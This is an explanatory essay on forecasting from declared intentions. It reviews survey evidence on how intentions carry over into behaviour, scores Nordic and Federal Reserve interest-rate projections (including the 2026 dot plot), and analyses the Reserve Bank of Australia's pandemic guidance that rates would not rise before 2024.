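Later reviews gave both lower and higher estimates of how much of a change in intentions carries over into behaviour. In 11 experiments on exercise, a change of 0.45 in intentions came with a change of only 0.15 in behaviour. In 25 experiments on exercise or diet, the figures were 0.64 and 0.41. Reviews that include only experiments that clearly changed intentions tend to overstate that change, and so understate the share that carries over. The ratio is therefore uncertain, but every review found a smaller change in behaviour than in intentions. A forecast should usually move only part of the way towards an actor's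 newly announced plan.

### Does a stable intention predict better?

Sheeran, Orbell and Trafimow (1999), in *Does the Temporal Stability of Behavioral Intentions Moderate Intention-Behavior and Past Behavior-Future*, asked 164 people twice before a winter vacation about their plans to study, and afterwards asked what they had done. People whose intentions had stayed the same were more likely to carry them out. When intentions had changed, past behaviour was the best predictor of how much people studied.

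The pooled exercise studies mentioned earlier also found that intentions predicted later behaviour better than past behaviour did only when the intentions were stable. Among people with stable intentions, the correlation with later behaviour was 0.60 for intentions and 0.50 for past behaviour. Among people with unstable intentions, it was 0.27 for intentions and 0.34 for past behaviour.

In *Does Intention Strength Moderate the Intention–Health Behavior Relationship for Covid-19 Protection Behaviors?*, Conner, Wilding and Norman (2023) surveyed 503 British adults in November 2021 and 445 of them again two months later. They asked about eight precautions, such as wearing a face covering in public, and measured the stability of each intention by how far it had moved on a seven-point scale. Among people with less stable intentions, each extra point of initial intention raised the odds of fully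 taking the precaution by about 37 percent. Among those with more stable intentions, each extra point slightly more than doubled the odds.

The researchers measured the second intention at the same time as the behaviour, so a forecaster could not have used the change in intention to predict the behaviour. Someone who had given up wearing a mask in December could report in January both that they had stopped and that they no longer intended to wear one. The change in intention would then partly reflect the outcome.

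A third survey avoids this problem. Norman, Wilding and Conner (2022), in *Does Temporal Stability Moderate Reasoned Action Approach Relations With Covid-19 Preventive Behaviors?*, measured the intentions and behaviour of 603 British adults in December 2020 and again a month later, then measured their behaviour once more after another month. Intentions again predicted behaviour better when they were more stable. Conner and colleagues also report that earlier research found this effect whether or not the second intention was measured at the same time as the behaviour.

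Conner and Norman describe a review of exercise research in which intention stability made a significant difference in 10 of 13 tests, making it the most consistent of 144 factors. However, *Intention stability assessed using residual change scores* (2017) reports that in one dataset the effect stopped being significant once the researchers removed possible outliers.

Researchers know less about why stability matters. A stable intention may predict behavior because the person still holds it when the time comes to act, or because it is a sign that the person is certain, cares about the goal or has few competing goals. Conner and colleagues found that the advantage of strong intentions disappeared once they accounted for stability, priority and conflict with other goals. They also note that researchers have found few if any ways to make intentions more stable, so hardly anyone has tested the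 effect by experiment. A forecaster can use stability to judge how reliable a plan is without knowing why it matters, but pressing an actor to repeat its plan may not make the plan more reliable.

Intentions are least likely to stay the same when people's lives are changing quickly. Cooke, Mabille and colleagues (2026), in *Do theory of planned behaviour constructs change during adolescent alcohol use onset?*, followed 1,548 Norwegian pupils from the age of about 13. Over 16 months, the share who had drunk alcohol in the past three months rose from 9 to 30 percent. A model based on the pupils' intentions and sense of control explained up to 60 percent of the variation in drinking when intentions were reported at the same time as the drinking. It explained 30 percent with answers from the previous survey (the paper gives this gap as twelve months in one place and four in another) and 16 percent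 with answers from 16 months earlier. The 60 percent figure is not a measure of forecasting accuracy, since pupils who already drink tend to say they expect to continue. But even the answers from 16 months earlier had some predictive value.

### Buying plans against past sales

Market researchers have asked whether people's buying plans predict sales better than simply assuming that sales will continue as before. Lee, Elango and Schnaars (1997) compared the two methods for cars and houses in the United States and found that past sales were the better predictor.

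Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, reached the opposite result with French and American car buyers and American wireless telephone customers. They adjusted the stated plans before using them to forecast sales. In one of their four methods, they calculated the share of intenders and the share of non-intenders who had bought in the previous period, then applied those rates to the new answers. Counting non-intenders matters because in many surveys they are so numerous that they make most of the purchases.

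An average of the four methods had errors about a third smaller than those of the sales forecast, but the absolute gain could be small. About 20 percent of the French households bought a car each year, and the sales forecast missed that share by only 0.66 of a percentage point on average. The American car data also allowed only seven forecasts.

To find out why the two studies disagreed, Armstrong and colleagues applied their own method to the earlier data and the earlier method to their own data. Past sales still gave better forecasts on the earlier data, and buying plans still did on theirs, so the difference seems to lie in the data. In the earlier study, the plans came from one set of households and the sales figures from industry publications, so nobody could calculate how often people who planned to buy had done so. The survey also offered only "yes", "no" and "maybe" as answers, and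 its sample of about 3,000 households a month was small for such infrequent purchases. Armstrong and colleagues think these features explain the result, but they could not show it. Their own success depended on comparing people's earlier plans with what those same people bought.

### When the question changes the behaviour

Asking people about a plan can make them more likely to carry it out. Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, cite research from 1993 in which consumers who had answered a survey about their buying intentions later bought more than similar consumers who had not. The effect was weaker among people who had experience with the product.

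The wording and order of questions also matter. In studies of sports centre use and cervical screening, asking people how much they would regret not going made their intentions better predictors of whether they went. Conner and Norman report that this effect occurred only when the regret question came before the question about intentions.

A follow-up survey can overstate how often people who were never interviewed carry out their plans. To check whether this could explain their results, Armstrong and colleagues used wireless sales figures from a separate sample of households and from a firm that tracks the market. Forecasts based on buying plans were still more accurate than those based on past sales.

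### From people to organisations

Armstrong had earlier listed conditions for intentions to be useful in forecasting. The event should be important, and the respondent should have a plan and be able to carry it out. New information should be unlikely to change the plan before then. The respondent should also be the one who decides, and should answer truthfully. A household that plans to buy a car this year meets most of these conditions. A pump firm that announces a factory three years ahead may meet only the first two. Its spokesperson doesn't make the decision, its directors may gain from exaggerating, and three years is long enough for new information to change the plan.

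The numbers from health and consumer surveys therefore shouldn't be applied to companies or governments. An organisation might follow through more often than a person because it has budgets, contracts and staff assigned to carry out the plan. It might also follow through less often, because a new chief executive who never shared the original intention can cancel the plan. A firm might be more committed to a plan it has announced publicly than a shopper is to a survey answer, but none of these experiments tested that.

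A pattern across many people need not hold for one person over time. *Beyond the cross‐section* describes a study of more than 7,000 adults in which healthier people were more active, but when a person's health declined, their activity tended to rise afterwards. Similarly, companies with steady plans might follow through more often than companies with changeable ones, but a particular company that changes its plan might only have updated its public statements promptly.

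The methods used to study people's plans apply to organisations better than the numerical results do. A forecaster can compare an organisation's earlier plans with what it did, ask about its plans again as the date approaches, and rely more on its record when the plan has changed. Judging how well this works requires evidence on organisations themselves, such as surveys that follow up firms' investment plans.

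## Central banks' interest-rate projections scored against their decisions

Some central banks publish forecasts of the interest rate that they set themselves. These forecasts are an unusually good test of whether an organisation does what it says it plans to do. A pump firm may drop a planned factory because its bank refuses a loan, but a central bank that wants its rate at 3 percent can set it there, so it hardly ever misses a forecast because it lacked the means to meet it. Each forecast gives a number and a date, so scorers don't have to decide whether a late or partial result counts. The banks publish on a regular schedule, so the record includes accurate forecasts that drew little attention as well as the famous misses. Traders also bet on the same rates, and their bets provide a second forecast to compare with the bank's.

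When a central bank's interest rate differs from its projection, it is usually because the committee revised its plan. The committee may have applied its usual rule to new data, adopted a different rule or gained new members. Few organisations follow a rule as regular as a central bank's, so these scores probably overstate how well organisations' declared intentions predict their actions in general.

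### How four central banks publish their plans

According to *Central Bank Forecasts of Policy Interest Rates* (Beechey and Österholm, 2013), the Reserve Bank of New Zealand was the first central bank to publish interest-rate projections. At the time of the study, it forecast the rate on 90-day bank bills, a form of short-term bank debt, which moves with market conditions as well as with the Reserve Bank's decisions. Norges Bank, the central bank of Norway, began publishing forecasts of its policy rate in October 2005, and Sweden's Riksbank followed in February 2007. Both had previously assumed in their economic forecasts that the rate would stay constant or follow market prices. Central banks that used those assumptions found their forecasts hard to produce and interpret.

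*The Evolution of Disagreement in the Dot Plot* (2023) explains that Federal Reserve officials have released economic forecasts since 2007, and that in 2012 each began adding the interest-rate path he or she would consider appropriate if those forecasts came true. The dot plot shows these individual views without names. There are 19 officials when every seat is full, but only 12 vote on the rate at any meeting. Newspapers usually report the median dot, though the Fed's rate-setting committee has not agreed to it. The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, September 2025* (2025) warns that the projections are neither a committee plan nor a decision.

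Officials submit different rate projections both because they expect different inflation and because they would respond differently to the same inflation. Disagreement about rates tends to accompany disagreement about inflation, but factors unrelated to the economic outlook also play a large part. The median projection therefore combines officials' forecasts of the economy with their differing views on how to set rates in response.

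### Norway and Sweden from 2005 to 2012

Beechey and Österholm compared the two Nordic banks' forecasts with the rates the banks later set. They scored market prices and a naive forecast of no change in the same way. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each in percentage points, a measure that gives large misses more weight.

| Forecast | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
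|---|---|---|---|
| Norges Bank | 0.43 | 1.46 | 2.18 |
| Market prices, Norway | 0.36 | 1.36 | 2.21 |
| No change, Norway | 0.79 | 1.81 | 2.41 |
| Riksbank | 0.43 | 1.74 | 2.60 |
| Market prices, Sweden | 0.44 | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| No change, Sweden | 0.76 | 1.92 | 2.58 |

The banks' forecasts for one quarter ahead were much better than assuming no change, but the advantage shrank quickly at longer horizons. Norges Bank's average squared error was 70 percent lower than that of a no-change forecast at one quarter, 35 percent lower at one year and 18 percent lower at two. The Riksbank's was 68 percent lower at one quarter and 18 percent lower at one year, but its forecasts did slightly worse than the no-change forecast at two years.

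Neither bank clearly outperformed traders, even though each was forecasting its own decisions. The only difference that approached statistical significance was for Sweden at the one-year horizon, where market prices were more accurate. Traders had read the banks' published projections, which may partly explain this accuracy.

Norges Bank, the Riksbank and market traders all expected much higher rates than they got. Two years ahead, the average forecast was 1.37 percentage points too high at Norges Bank and 2.01 points too high at the Riksbank. The rates implied by market prices were too high by 1.41 and 1.90 points. Much of this error came from forecasts made before the 2008 financial crisis, when nobody foresaw the sudden cuts that followed. The study had only 16 two-year forecasts for Norway and 20 for Sweden, and they overlapped, so a single shock affected many of them. A sample without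 a crisis could have given much better scores.

In a 2011 study of New Zealand's official interest-rate forecasts and British market rates, Goodhart and Lim found the forecasts excellent for the coming quarter, reasonable for the next and "useless thereafter". Beechey and Österholm dispute this, because Norges Bank's forecasts beat the naive forecast at every horizon and the Riksbank's beat it up to a year ahead. But none of those advantages was statistically significant, so their results are only weak evidence against Goodhart and Lim's conclusion.

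### The American dots are informative until they go stale

Traders use such forecasts but don't fully adopt them. *Quantitative forward guidance through interest rate projections* (2022), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, covers New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States. In all four, traders anticipated part of each change in the central bank's projected rate path. When a new path surprised them, market rates moved towards it by much less than the full surprise, and the response was weaker at longer horizons. The researchers found that the paths moved market rates even when they accounted for the economic forecasts that the banks published alongside them, so the paths contained information that outsiders could not get from those forecasts alone.

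*Anchored to the Dot Plot* (Engstrom, 2026) found that the Federal Reserve's dots had lower errors at many horizons than surveys of professional forecasters, statistical models that extrapolate from past data, and several of the market-based forecasts tested. This justifies putting some weight on the dots when they come out. The result is stronger than the Nordic banks', but the periods and methods differ, so it doesn't show that American officials are better at predicting their own decisions.

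The Federal Reserve updates the dots only four times a year, so they can go out of date between updates. Suppose the median dot in December puts next year's rate at 1 percent, and by February new inflation figures justify a forecast of 2 percent. A forecaster who still gives weight to the December dots might predict 1.6 percent. If the rate then turns out to be 2 percent, her forecast moved away from the dots in the right direction, but not far enough.

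Engstrom tested for this pattern. If forecasters used the dots efficiently, the gap between their current forecast and the previous quarter's dots would not predict their later errors. In the surveys it did, even after he controlled for economic conditions and other known predictors. Market-based forecasts showed a weaker version of the pattern. Survey forecasters were already slow to revise before the dots existed, but this did not account for the whole effect.

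An old projection can mislead forecasters even after officials have hinted at a new one, as the rate rises of 2022 show. In December 2021 the median official projected a fairly gradual increase. By early 2022, inflation data and officials' remarks pointed to a faster one, but surveys and market rates moved away from the December projections only slowly. A forecaster should estimate what each official would project today, and give the published projections less weight as news accumulates.

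### What a 25-basis-point surprise is worth

Economists can estimate how much weight to give a new projection. *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (2026), a letter published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in September, estimates this weight in stages.

The economists first measured the surprise in each projection by subtracting the median dot that market participants expected from the published one. The New York Fed surveys these expectations before each release. The surprise was typically between 12 and 26 basis points, depending on the horizon, but it was always zero for the December projection for the end of the same year, which was only two weeks away.

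They then looked at what happened to market prices for the same future dates. Leaving out a control for earlier market movements, the test was:

change in market rate = α + β × surprise + error

β, the share of a surprise in the median dot that passes into market rates, would be 1 if traders took the dots as firm promises and 0 if they ignored them. It was 0.22 in daily data from 2015 to 2026 and 0.20 in the 30 minutes around each release. A median dot 25 basis points above expectations therefore immediately raised market rates by only about 5 basis points.

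Traders discounted distant projections more heavily. In the 30-minute data, β was 0.24 for the end of the current year, 0.26 for the end of the next year and 0.13 for the year after that. In daily data, the estimate for one year further out was 0.10, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Traders responded about as much when the officials' dots were spread out as when they were close together, so disagreement among the officials did not explain the discount.

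The economists next tested whether traders took a high dot as a sign that officials expected strong growth or high inflation. If so, the surprises in officials' economic forecasts should explain the market's response. Adding those surprises to the test lowered β only from 0.23 to 0.20, which suggests that traders were learning mainly about the officials' reaction functions.

The last stage followed the dots and market rates from quarter to quarter as the date they referred to came closer. When they differed, each tended to move towards the other. One year before that date, market rates typically closed about 27 percent of the gap in a quarter, and the dots closed about 10 percent. Two years before it, the figures were 13 and 9 percent.

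Suppose officials and traders both expect a rate of 3.00 percent in two years. The new median dot is then published at 3.25 percent, and market rates rise to 3.05. Over the next two quarters or so, market rates climb to about 3.18. The dots rise a little further, then fall back to the same level as market rates. When the date arrives, the actual rate is on average also about 3.18 percent, 18 basis points above the original expectation.

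The rate therefore moved by about 72 percent of the original surprise, so the officials overshot, but traders had at first allowed for only 20 percent. A forecaster starting from the market's 3.05 percent would have done best, on average, to move about two-thirds of the way towards the officials' 3.25 percent. The 72 percent applies only to the surprising part of a projection. Multiplying the whole 3.25 percent forecast by 0.72 would give 2.34 percent, well below what either the traders or the officials expected.

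The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 90 percent confidence band about 40 basis points wide by the end of the two years. If the band is roughly centred on 18 basis points, it runs from slightly below zero to 38. The right response to the surprise could therefore be to ignore it, or to expect one and a half times what the officials projected. The model accounts for only 2 percent of the variation in quarterly market movements, so a trader who knew about the pattern could not easily have profited from it.

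That band describes uncertainty about the average response, and the rate in any particular year can fall far outside it. In the Nordic data, the typical error two years ahead was more than 2 percentage points, over ten times the 13-basis-point gap between the market's first reaction and the eventual outcome. Choosing the right discount improves a long-range forecast a little, but most of the error comes from events that neither officials nor traders foresaw.

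### The projections for 2026

In March 2026, the median Federal Reserve official thought the Fed's interest rate should be 3.4 percent at the end of the year, which implied one cut. By June the figure was 3.8 percent (investingLive, 2026). Between March and June, a war with Iran pushed up fuel prices, and the median forecast for year-end inflation rose from 2.7 to 3.6 percent. The officials faced new circumstances, so the change in their projections need not mean their goals had changed.

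The Federal Reserve sets its interest rate as a range a quarter of a percentage point wide, which in June was 3.50 to 3.75 percent. Each dot in its projections marks the middle of the range one official favored. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*, reported that in the June dots one official wanted a cut, eight wanted no change and nine wanted at least one rise. The median of 18 dots is halfway between the ninth and the tenth, which were 3.625 and 3.875 percent. The published median was therefore 3.75 percent, rounded to 3.8, a rate no official had chosen.

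Kevin Warsh, the new chair, declined to submit a nineteenth dot, which would have put the median on one side or the other. He had told senators at his confirmation hearing in April that "I don't believe in forward guidance", as quoted in Money and Banking's *Warsh's Communications Dilemma* (2026). In June he encouraged his colleagues to keep submitting projections, but joked that they had used pencils with big erasers and did not feel bound for even six weeks. He also set up a task force to review the Federal Reserve's communications, including the dot plot.

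In June, traders already thought a rise by September was very likely. In July the committee left the rate unchanged, with most members preferring to wait for more information. In September it voted 12 to 0 to raise the range to 3.75 to 4.00 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026). The median projection for the end of the year was now 4.1 percent (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026), and Warsh had again submitted none. The median implied one more rise in 2026, while market prices implied a path of four moves (ActionForex, *Fed Raises Rates 25bp to 3.75–4.00%*, 2026).

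In October the committee held the rate steady. Two members, Cook and Hammack, wanted another rise, according to Gioino (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*. The next decision was due on 9 December. By 30 November traders had fully priced in a rise of a quarter point, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), in *美联储审视点阵图，学者建议改用12个月滚动预测*. That rise would take the middle of the range to about 4.1 percent, and no change would leave it at about 3.9. The year's projections can already be scored against both outcomes:

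| Projection made in | Median for the end of 2026 | Miss if the rate rises in December | Miss if it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 3.4% | 0.7 points too low | 0.5 points too low |
| June | 3.8% | 0.3 points too low | 0.1 points too low |
| September | 4.1% | None | 0.2 points too high |

In either case, the March projection is less accurate than a simple forecast of no change, because it pointed to a cut in a year when the rate rose, while the June projection is more accurate. A single year that included a war is weak evidence of the dots' usual accuracy, but it shows how quickly a plan can lose its predictive value when the facts behind it change, even when the officials making the forecast control the rate and are looking at most nine months ahead.

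### Whether to publish at all

The case for publishing interest-rate projections starts with the evidence that they contain information. If they reveal how officials will respond to events, households and firms can act on this before the rate changes. The Chicago economists argue that this makes monetary policy work faster. Beechey and Österholm thought the worry that poor official forecasts could make private ones worse was unwarranted, because the Nordic banks were about as accurate as markets.

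Critics reply that the forecasts are often wrong and that people take them too literally. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, argues that the dot plot does more harm than good. Engstrom's results partly support this complaint, since outsiders do seem to rely on the dots for too long. But the results also show that the dots beat many of the alternatives on the day they appear, so forecasters would lose a useful source if the Fed dropped them. Money and Banking's *Dot-ology* (2019) defends the chart on the grounds that the dots are only individual baseline forecasts and that the future is hard for anyone to predict.

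Warsh has long made a different objection, that guidance locks policymakers into a path and makes them slow to respond to new data. If he is right, publishing a plan makes officials more likely to follow it, so the dots would become more accurate and more useful to forecasters, but policy would be worse. This argument is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the dots keep missing, and with Warsh's own remark about erasers.

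Jon Hilsenrath, a visiting scholar at Duke University, thinks Federal Reserve officials do feel pressure to follow their projections, because the projections are for the end of the year. The March and September projections share that date, but by September it is so close that investors read the median as a promise, and officials may then crowd their decisions into the remaining months. According to 金融界, he counted 39 major turning points in policy since 2007, including the start and end of rate cycles and changes to the Fed's holdings of bonds and other assets. About two-thirds came in the last months of the year, compared with 32 percent in the previous two decades or so.

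He gives 2025 as an example. The September median projection implied cuts totalling 75 basis points by the end of the year, including the 25 that the committee had just made. A government shutdown then disrupted the release of economic data, but the committee still made the full 75 basis points of cuts. That fits his argument, but it would also have happened if the economy had developed as officials expected. His count is also limited as evidence, because it covers only 39 turning points, so the timing of one or two crises could affect the result, and classifying turning points requires judgment.

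Hilsenrath proposes that each projection look 12 months ahead. In March, officials would forecast the following March, and in June, the following June. Giving every projection the same horizon would make their accuracy easier to compare, but no two projections would refer to the same date. In 2026, outsiders could see the median projection for December rise from 3.4 to 3.8 to 4.1 percent. A purely rolling system would not show such revisions, but publishing projections for several horizons each time would.

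Another proposal is to ask officials for probabilities. Purdue University's *Blurring the dots to enhance the picture* contrasts a single-number forecast with one that spreads probability over a range of outcomes. Suppose an official sees a 55 percent chance that a rate of 3.6 percent will be right at the end of the year, and a 45 percent chance that inflation will require 4.4 percent. A dot at 3.6 doesn't show the second possibility, and it looks the same as the dot of a colleague who is almost certain of 3.6. Yes-or-no survey answers have the same problem.

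The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) already draws a band of uncertainty around the median forecast for growth. The band's width comes from the errors of private and government forecasters over the previous 20 years, so it can't show when officials are less sure than usual, as they might be during a war. Officials could show this by publishing their own probabilities, and after a few years outsiders could check whether events given a 45 percent chance happened about 45 percent of the time.

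Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, said in November 2026 that announcing a rate path has limited value in normal times, and that outsiders need to know officials' reaction function, meaning how they will respond to changes in the economy. Saphir notes that the current dot plot conveys this poorly because it doesn't link each official's dot to the same official's forecasts for inflation and jobs. Publishing those links would let outsiders estimate each official's reaction function.

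Warsh has moved in Paulson's direction without using numbers. At a conference in Jackson Hole in August, he said the committee must be confident that underlying inflation is moving to its target "clearly and at sufficient speed". In September he said the committee had judged that this standard was not met, and the committee raised the rate. Investors had still learned about his plans without the chair's dot. Expectations of a rise had grown beforehand, which the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) attribute partly to the committee's communications and partly to inflation data.

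It is hard, though, to hold anyone to a condition without numbers. In the Federal Reserve's October transcript (2026), Warsh again called inflation too high, but the committee waited for more information. An outsider who knew the standard word for word could not have used it to predict whether a rise would come in September, October or December.

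## Australia's guidance that rates would not rise before 2024

During the pandemic, the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) went further than Warsh did in 2026 by stating a numerical condition for raising its interest rate and when it expected that condition to be met. It expected this to happen in 2024 at the earliest, but it first raised the rate in May 2022. The RBA's own review of November 2022 sets out the wording of each statement. A government-appointed panel then studied the board's papers and interviewed its members for the RBA Review's *An RBA fit for the future* (2023). Outsiders can therefore examine how the bank made its plan as well as how the plan turned out.

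### What the bank announced

| Date | Announcement | Cash rate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | No rise until there is progress towards full employment and the board is confident that inflation will stay within 2 to 3 percent | 0.25% |
| October 2020 | No rise until actual inflation is "sustainably" within that range, and none expected for at least three years | 0.25% |
| November 2020 | The same guidance, with a rate cut | 0.10% |
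| February 2021 | The board does not expect to meet the condition until 2024 at the earliest | 0.10% |
| July 2021 | In the bank's "central scenario", inflation does not meet the condition before 2024 | 0.10% |
| November 2021 | The rate could stay the same until 2024, but an earlier rise is possible | 0.10% |
| May 2022 | First rise | 0.35% |
| November 2022 | Latest of several further rises | 2.85% |

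The cash rate is the interest rate that the bank sets. In November 2021 the bank also abandoned its yield target, a pledge to hold down the interest rate on a three-year government bond.

### A rule, a forecast and a date

To produce its guidance, the RBA forecast the economy, explained the rule it would follow, and worked out when it would first raise rates under that rule. Governor Lowe set out this reasoning in *Today's monetary policy decision* in November 2020. He said the board would wait for inflation to rise before raising rates, which would require faster wage growth and lower unemployment. Because these would take some years, he expected no rate rise for at least three years.

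| Part | What the RBA stated | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | No rise until inflation is sustainably within 2 to 3 percent | The bank did not raise the rate before inflation reached the range |
| Forecast | Inflation will not meet that test before 2024 | The board judged in May 2022 that it had |
| Date | No rise before 2024 | The first rise came 20 months before 2024 began |

When the bank's inflation forecast proved wrong, so did the 2024 date. In February 2021 the bank expected underlying inflation, which leaves out the most extreme price changes, to be 1.75 percent in mid-2023. It had already reached 2.1 percent by the September quarter of 2021, and the bank had forecast 1.7 percent for that quarter. The RBA Review ranks that miss among the bank's largest since the early 1990s, and the next two were larger. Consumer prices rose 5.1 percent in the year to March 2022, according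 to *Monetary Policy Tools with Near Zero Policy Rates* (Orphanides 2023), a paper written for the Review panel.

Someone who believed the guidance in November 2020 would have predicted a cash rate of 0.10 percent two years later. The prediction would have been 2.75 percentage points too low, close to the Riksbank's typical two-year error in the earlier Nordic study.

The rule held, but only on a generous reading. By May 2022 inflation was well above the range, and the bank had never defined "sustainably". Underlying inflation had entered the range in the previous September quarter, yet the board waited about six months after seeing that figure before raising rates. In March 2021 Lowe had said that wage growth would probably need to stay above 3 percent, but when the board raised rates it relied partly on what businesses told it about wages. The rule was useful for predicting that rates would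 not rise while inflation was low, but much less useful for predicting when they would rise after that.

A forecaster could have accepted the bank's rule for raising rates but used a different forecast. During 2021, traders' expectations moved toward an earlier rise. By the board's October meeting, market prices implied a first rise around the end of 2022, which was more than half a year after the actual rise but about a year closer to it than the bank's date.

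### Did the intention change?

The bank revised its rule for raising rates in October 2020. Until then, a confident forecast of inflation within the range could have justified a rise. In *The Recovery from a Very Uneven Recession*, Lowe (2020) said that the bank would now put more weight on actual inflation because inflation had become less predictable. Yet in the same speech he relied on the bank's forecasts to say that rates would probably not rise for at least three years.

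This revision cannot explain why the rise came early, because waiting for actual inflation normally delays a rise longer than acting on forecasts. Under the old test the board might have raised rates sooner, since its staff forecast in November 2021 that underlying inflation would be 2.5 percent, the middle of the target range, by the end of 2023. Orphanides calls the change "unwise" because interest rates take time to affect prices. The RBA Review found no evidence in the board's papers that anyone had explained the greater risk of inflation overshooting.

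The new rule was partly Odyssean, in the terms used earlier for the Federal Reserve, because it committed the bank to wait longer than usual before raising rates. The date was Delphic, meaning that it was a forecast. The date was also hardly a board decision. The panel found that members received no written briefing on it before Lowe's speech, although a 2019 paper had warned them about the risks of guidance tied to a date.

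The bank's goals and governor stayed the same. Both reviews suggest that it would have left the rate at 0.10 percent until 2024 if inflation had stayed low, so its case is like that of the pump firm whose orders fell.

### Why people heard a promise

In February 2021 a journalist asked Lowe whether his pledge of three to four years was too good to be true. He replied, "I haven't pledged anything." His deputy said in May that the state of the economy mattered, "not the calendar". These corrections had little effect. The property site Elite Agent had already reported, in its headline on the October speech, that the cash rate would not rise for three years.

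The RBA gives several reasons. A year is easier to remember than a set of economic conditions, and officials repeated "2024" often enough that people remembered it. The conditions were also confusing, especially after Lowe put a number on wage growth, which led many commentators to think the bank had a wages target.

The wording was also one-sided. "At least three years" allowed for a later rise if the economy did badly, but officials did not say publicly what they would do if it did well. The board considered describing the uncertainty more fully, but worried that this would make its message of support less clear and weaken the policy, which worked by persuading people that rates would stay low.

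An unusually large share of Australian home loans have variable rates, so many borrowers soon felt the increases. The New Daily's *RBA moves to regain public trust after interest rates advice damages reputation* (2022) describes public anger over mortgage bills. New home-loan commitments had risen by as much as 77 percent in the two years after March 2020, but government grants and pandemic savings also encouraged buyers, and nobody knows how many people borrowed because of the 2024 date.

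By Owens's standard, the RBA still had a duty to warn people if its plan changed, and its warning was weak. In November 2021 the bank acknowledged that rates could rise before 2024, but Lowe kept saying that a rise in 2022 was unlikely.

The bank's own review concluded that the bank should have explained the conditions more clearly, while the RBA Review concluded that messages for the public cannot rely on detailed caveats at all. The second conclusion is more convincing, because Lowe and his deputy had stated the main caveat plainly and many people still heard a promise.

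### How the yield target held the date in place

In March 2020 the bank said it would keep the yield on three-year government bonds at about 0.25 percent, buying bonds if necessary. It cut the target to 0.10 percent that November.

A safe bond's yield roughly follows the average cash rate that investors expect until it matures. Suppose a bond has three years left, and investors expect a cash rate of 0.10 percent for two years and 1.10 percent in the third. They will want a yield of about 0.43 percent. If the bank tries to hold the yield at 0.10 percent, they will sell, and the bank will have to keep buying. Any hint from officials that the cash rate would rise before the bond matured would therefore have undermined the target.

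The RBA's *Review of the Yield Target*, from June 2022, identifies several points at which the bank could have loosened this tie:

- In September 2020 it could have kept the target on a bond maturing in April 2023. It announced a move to one maturing in April 2024, although the downturn had been milder than it had feared.
- In February and March 2021 investors began to doubt the target. The bank bought 7 billion Australian dollars of bonds in late February, made it more expensive to bet against the target, and publicly recommitted to it.
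- In July 2021 senior staff discussed ending it. The board declined to extend it to a later bond but kept the April 2024 one.

In August and September the bond's yield fell almost to zero, so abandoning the target would have been easy. The September quarter's inflation figures came out on 27 October, and the bank stopped defending the target. The yield jumped from 0.24 to 0.77 percent over two days. The board formally ended the target the following week. According to the RBA Review, nobody had told the board that some senior staff favoured abandoning it in mid-2021.

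The panel also suggests that the guidance may have made the bank slower to raise its inflation forecasts, because higher forecasts could have forced it to change the date. If so, the date was influencing the forecasts it was supposed to be based on. This is hard to prove, because the International Monetary Fund and private economists had no date to protect and their inflation forecasts for 2022 changed in much the same way.

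Orphanides puts more blame on a separate programme of buying longer-term bonds, which began in November 2020. He argues that the extra stimulus meant rates would have to rise sooner, which made the yield target untenable. Market expectations moved away from the target after the bank extended the programme in February 2021. But good news about vaccines and a large American spending package arrived at around the same time, so the timing doesn't establish that the bond programme caused the shift.

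### Was the guidance good insurance?

The bank defends its guidance as insurance against a disaster. In March 2020, credible predictions had unemployment going well beyond 10 percent without strong support, and the cash rate was already too low to cut much further. The bank could raise rates if the economy did well, but it would have few tools left if the economy did badly. The three-year bond yield fell by 0.24 percentage points on the day of the first announcement, and borrowing became cheaper, though the bank cannot separate the effect of its guidance from that of its other measures.

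This defence is strong for March 2020. But the bank gave no explicit date then, and the yield target only implied one. It added "at least three years" in October, when a recovery was under way. The argument also assumes that the bank could easily change course if things went well, which the date and the yield target made harder.

The critics do not dispute the need for the initial support. Orphanides considers the support provided in 2020 appropriate but thinks the bank was too slow to withdraw it. A simple policy rule he tested implied that policy should tighten earlier than the bank recognised. The RBA Review says the board looked at scenarios with higher inflation in August and November 2020, but not at what they would mean for interest rates. It cites an estimate that unusually loose monetary policy added 0.6 percentage points to inflation in 2022. Annual inflation reached 7.8 percent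 late that year, so by that estimate loose policy accounts for only a small part of it, though the damage to the bank's credibility is harder to measure.

Other central banks show that a date could come with less risk:

| Central bank | Dated guidance or forecast | First rise |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | March 2020: no change for at least a year | October 2021 |
| Canada | October 2020: not until 2023. April 2021: second half of 2022 | March 2022 |
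| Australia | October 2020: at least three years. February 2021: 2024 at the earliest | May 2022 |
| Sweden | February 2022: second half of 2024 | April 2022 |

New Zealand kept to its date, which was only a year away. Canada started with a horizon much like Australia's but shortened it as the economy improved, and missed its date by months. Sweden published a new forecast in February 2022 and raised rates within about three months.

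Like the famous failures discussed earlier, these cases can't show how often dated guidance fails, and the same shock hit all four countries. But the Australian case does show that an actor can keep its goals and its rule and still miss its date by a wide margin, and that a second commitment based on that date can delay the correction.

### What the bank changed

After its 2022 review, the RBA went back to giving short-term guidance in general terms, and only when it seemed useful. It would usually explain its rule for setting rates, publish its economic forecasts and leave outsiders to work out the timing. It chose not to publish its own interest-rate projections. It kept the option of stronger guidance when rates are near zero, and preferred guidance that depends on economic conditions to guidance that names a date. The board also agreed to examine a wider range of scenarios before using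 such tools.

The RBA's *Framework for Additional Monetary Policy Tools at Low Interest Rates* (2026) turned these lessons into a formal procedure, including crisis drills and regular reviews of any tool in use. In *Additional Monetary Policy Tools*, Assistant Governor Kent advised planning the exit from the start and generally tying commitments to economic outcomes. The RBA accepts in the framework that the pandemic episode will probably make future guidance less believable.

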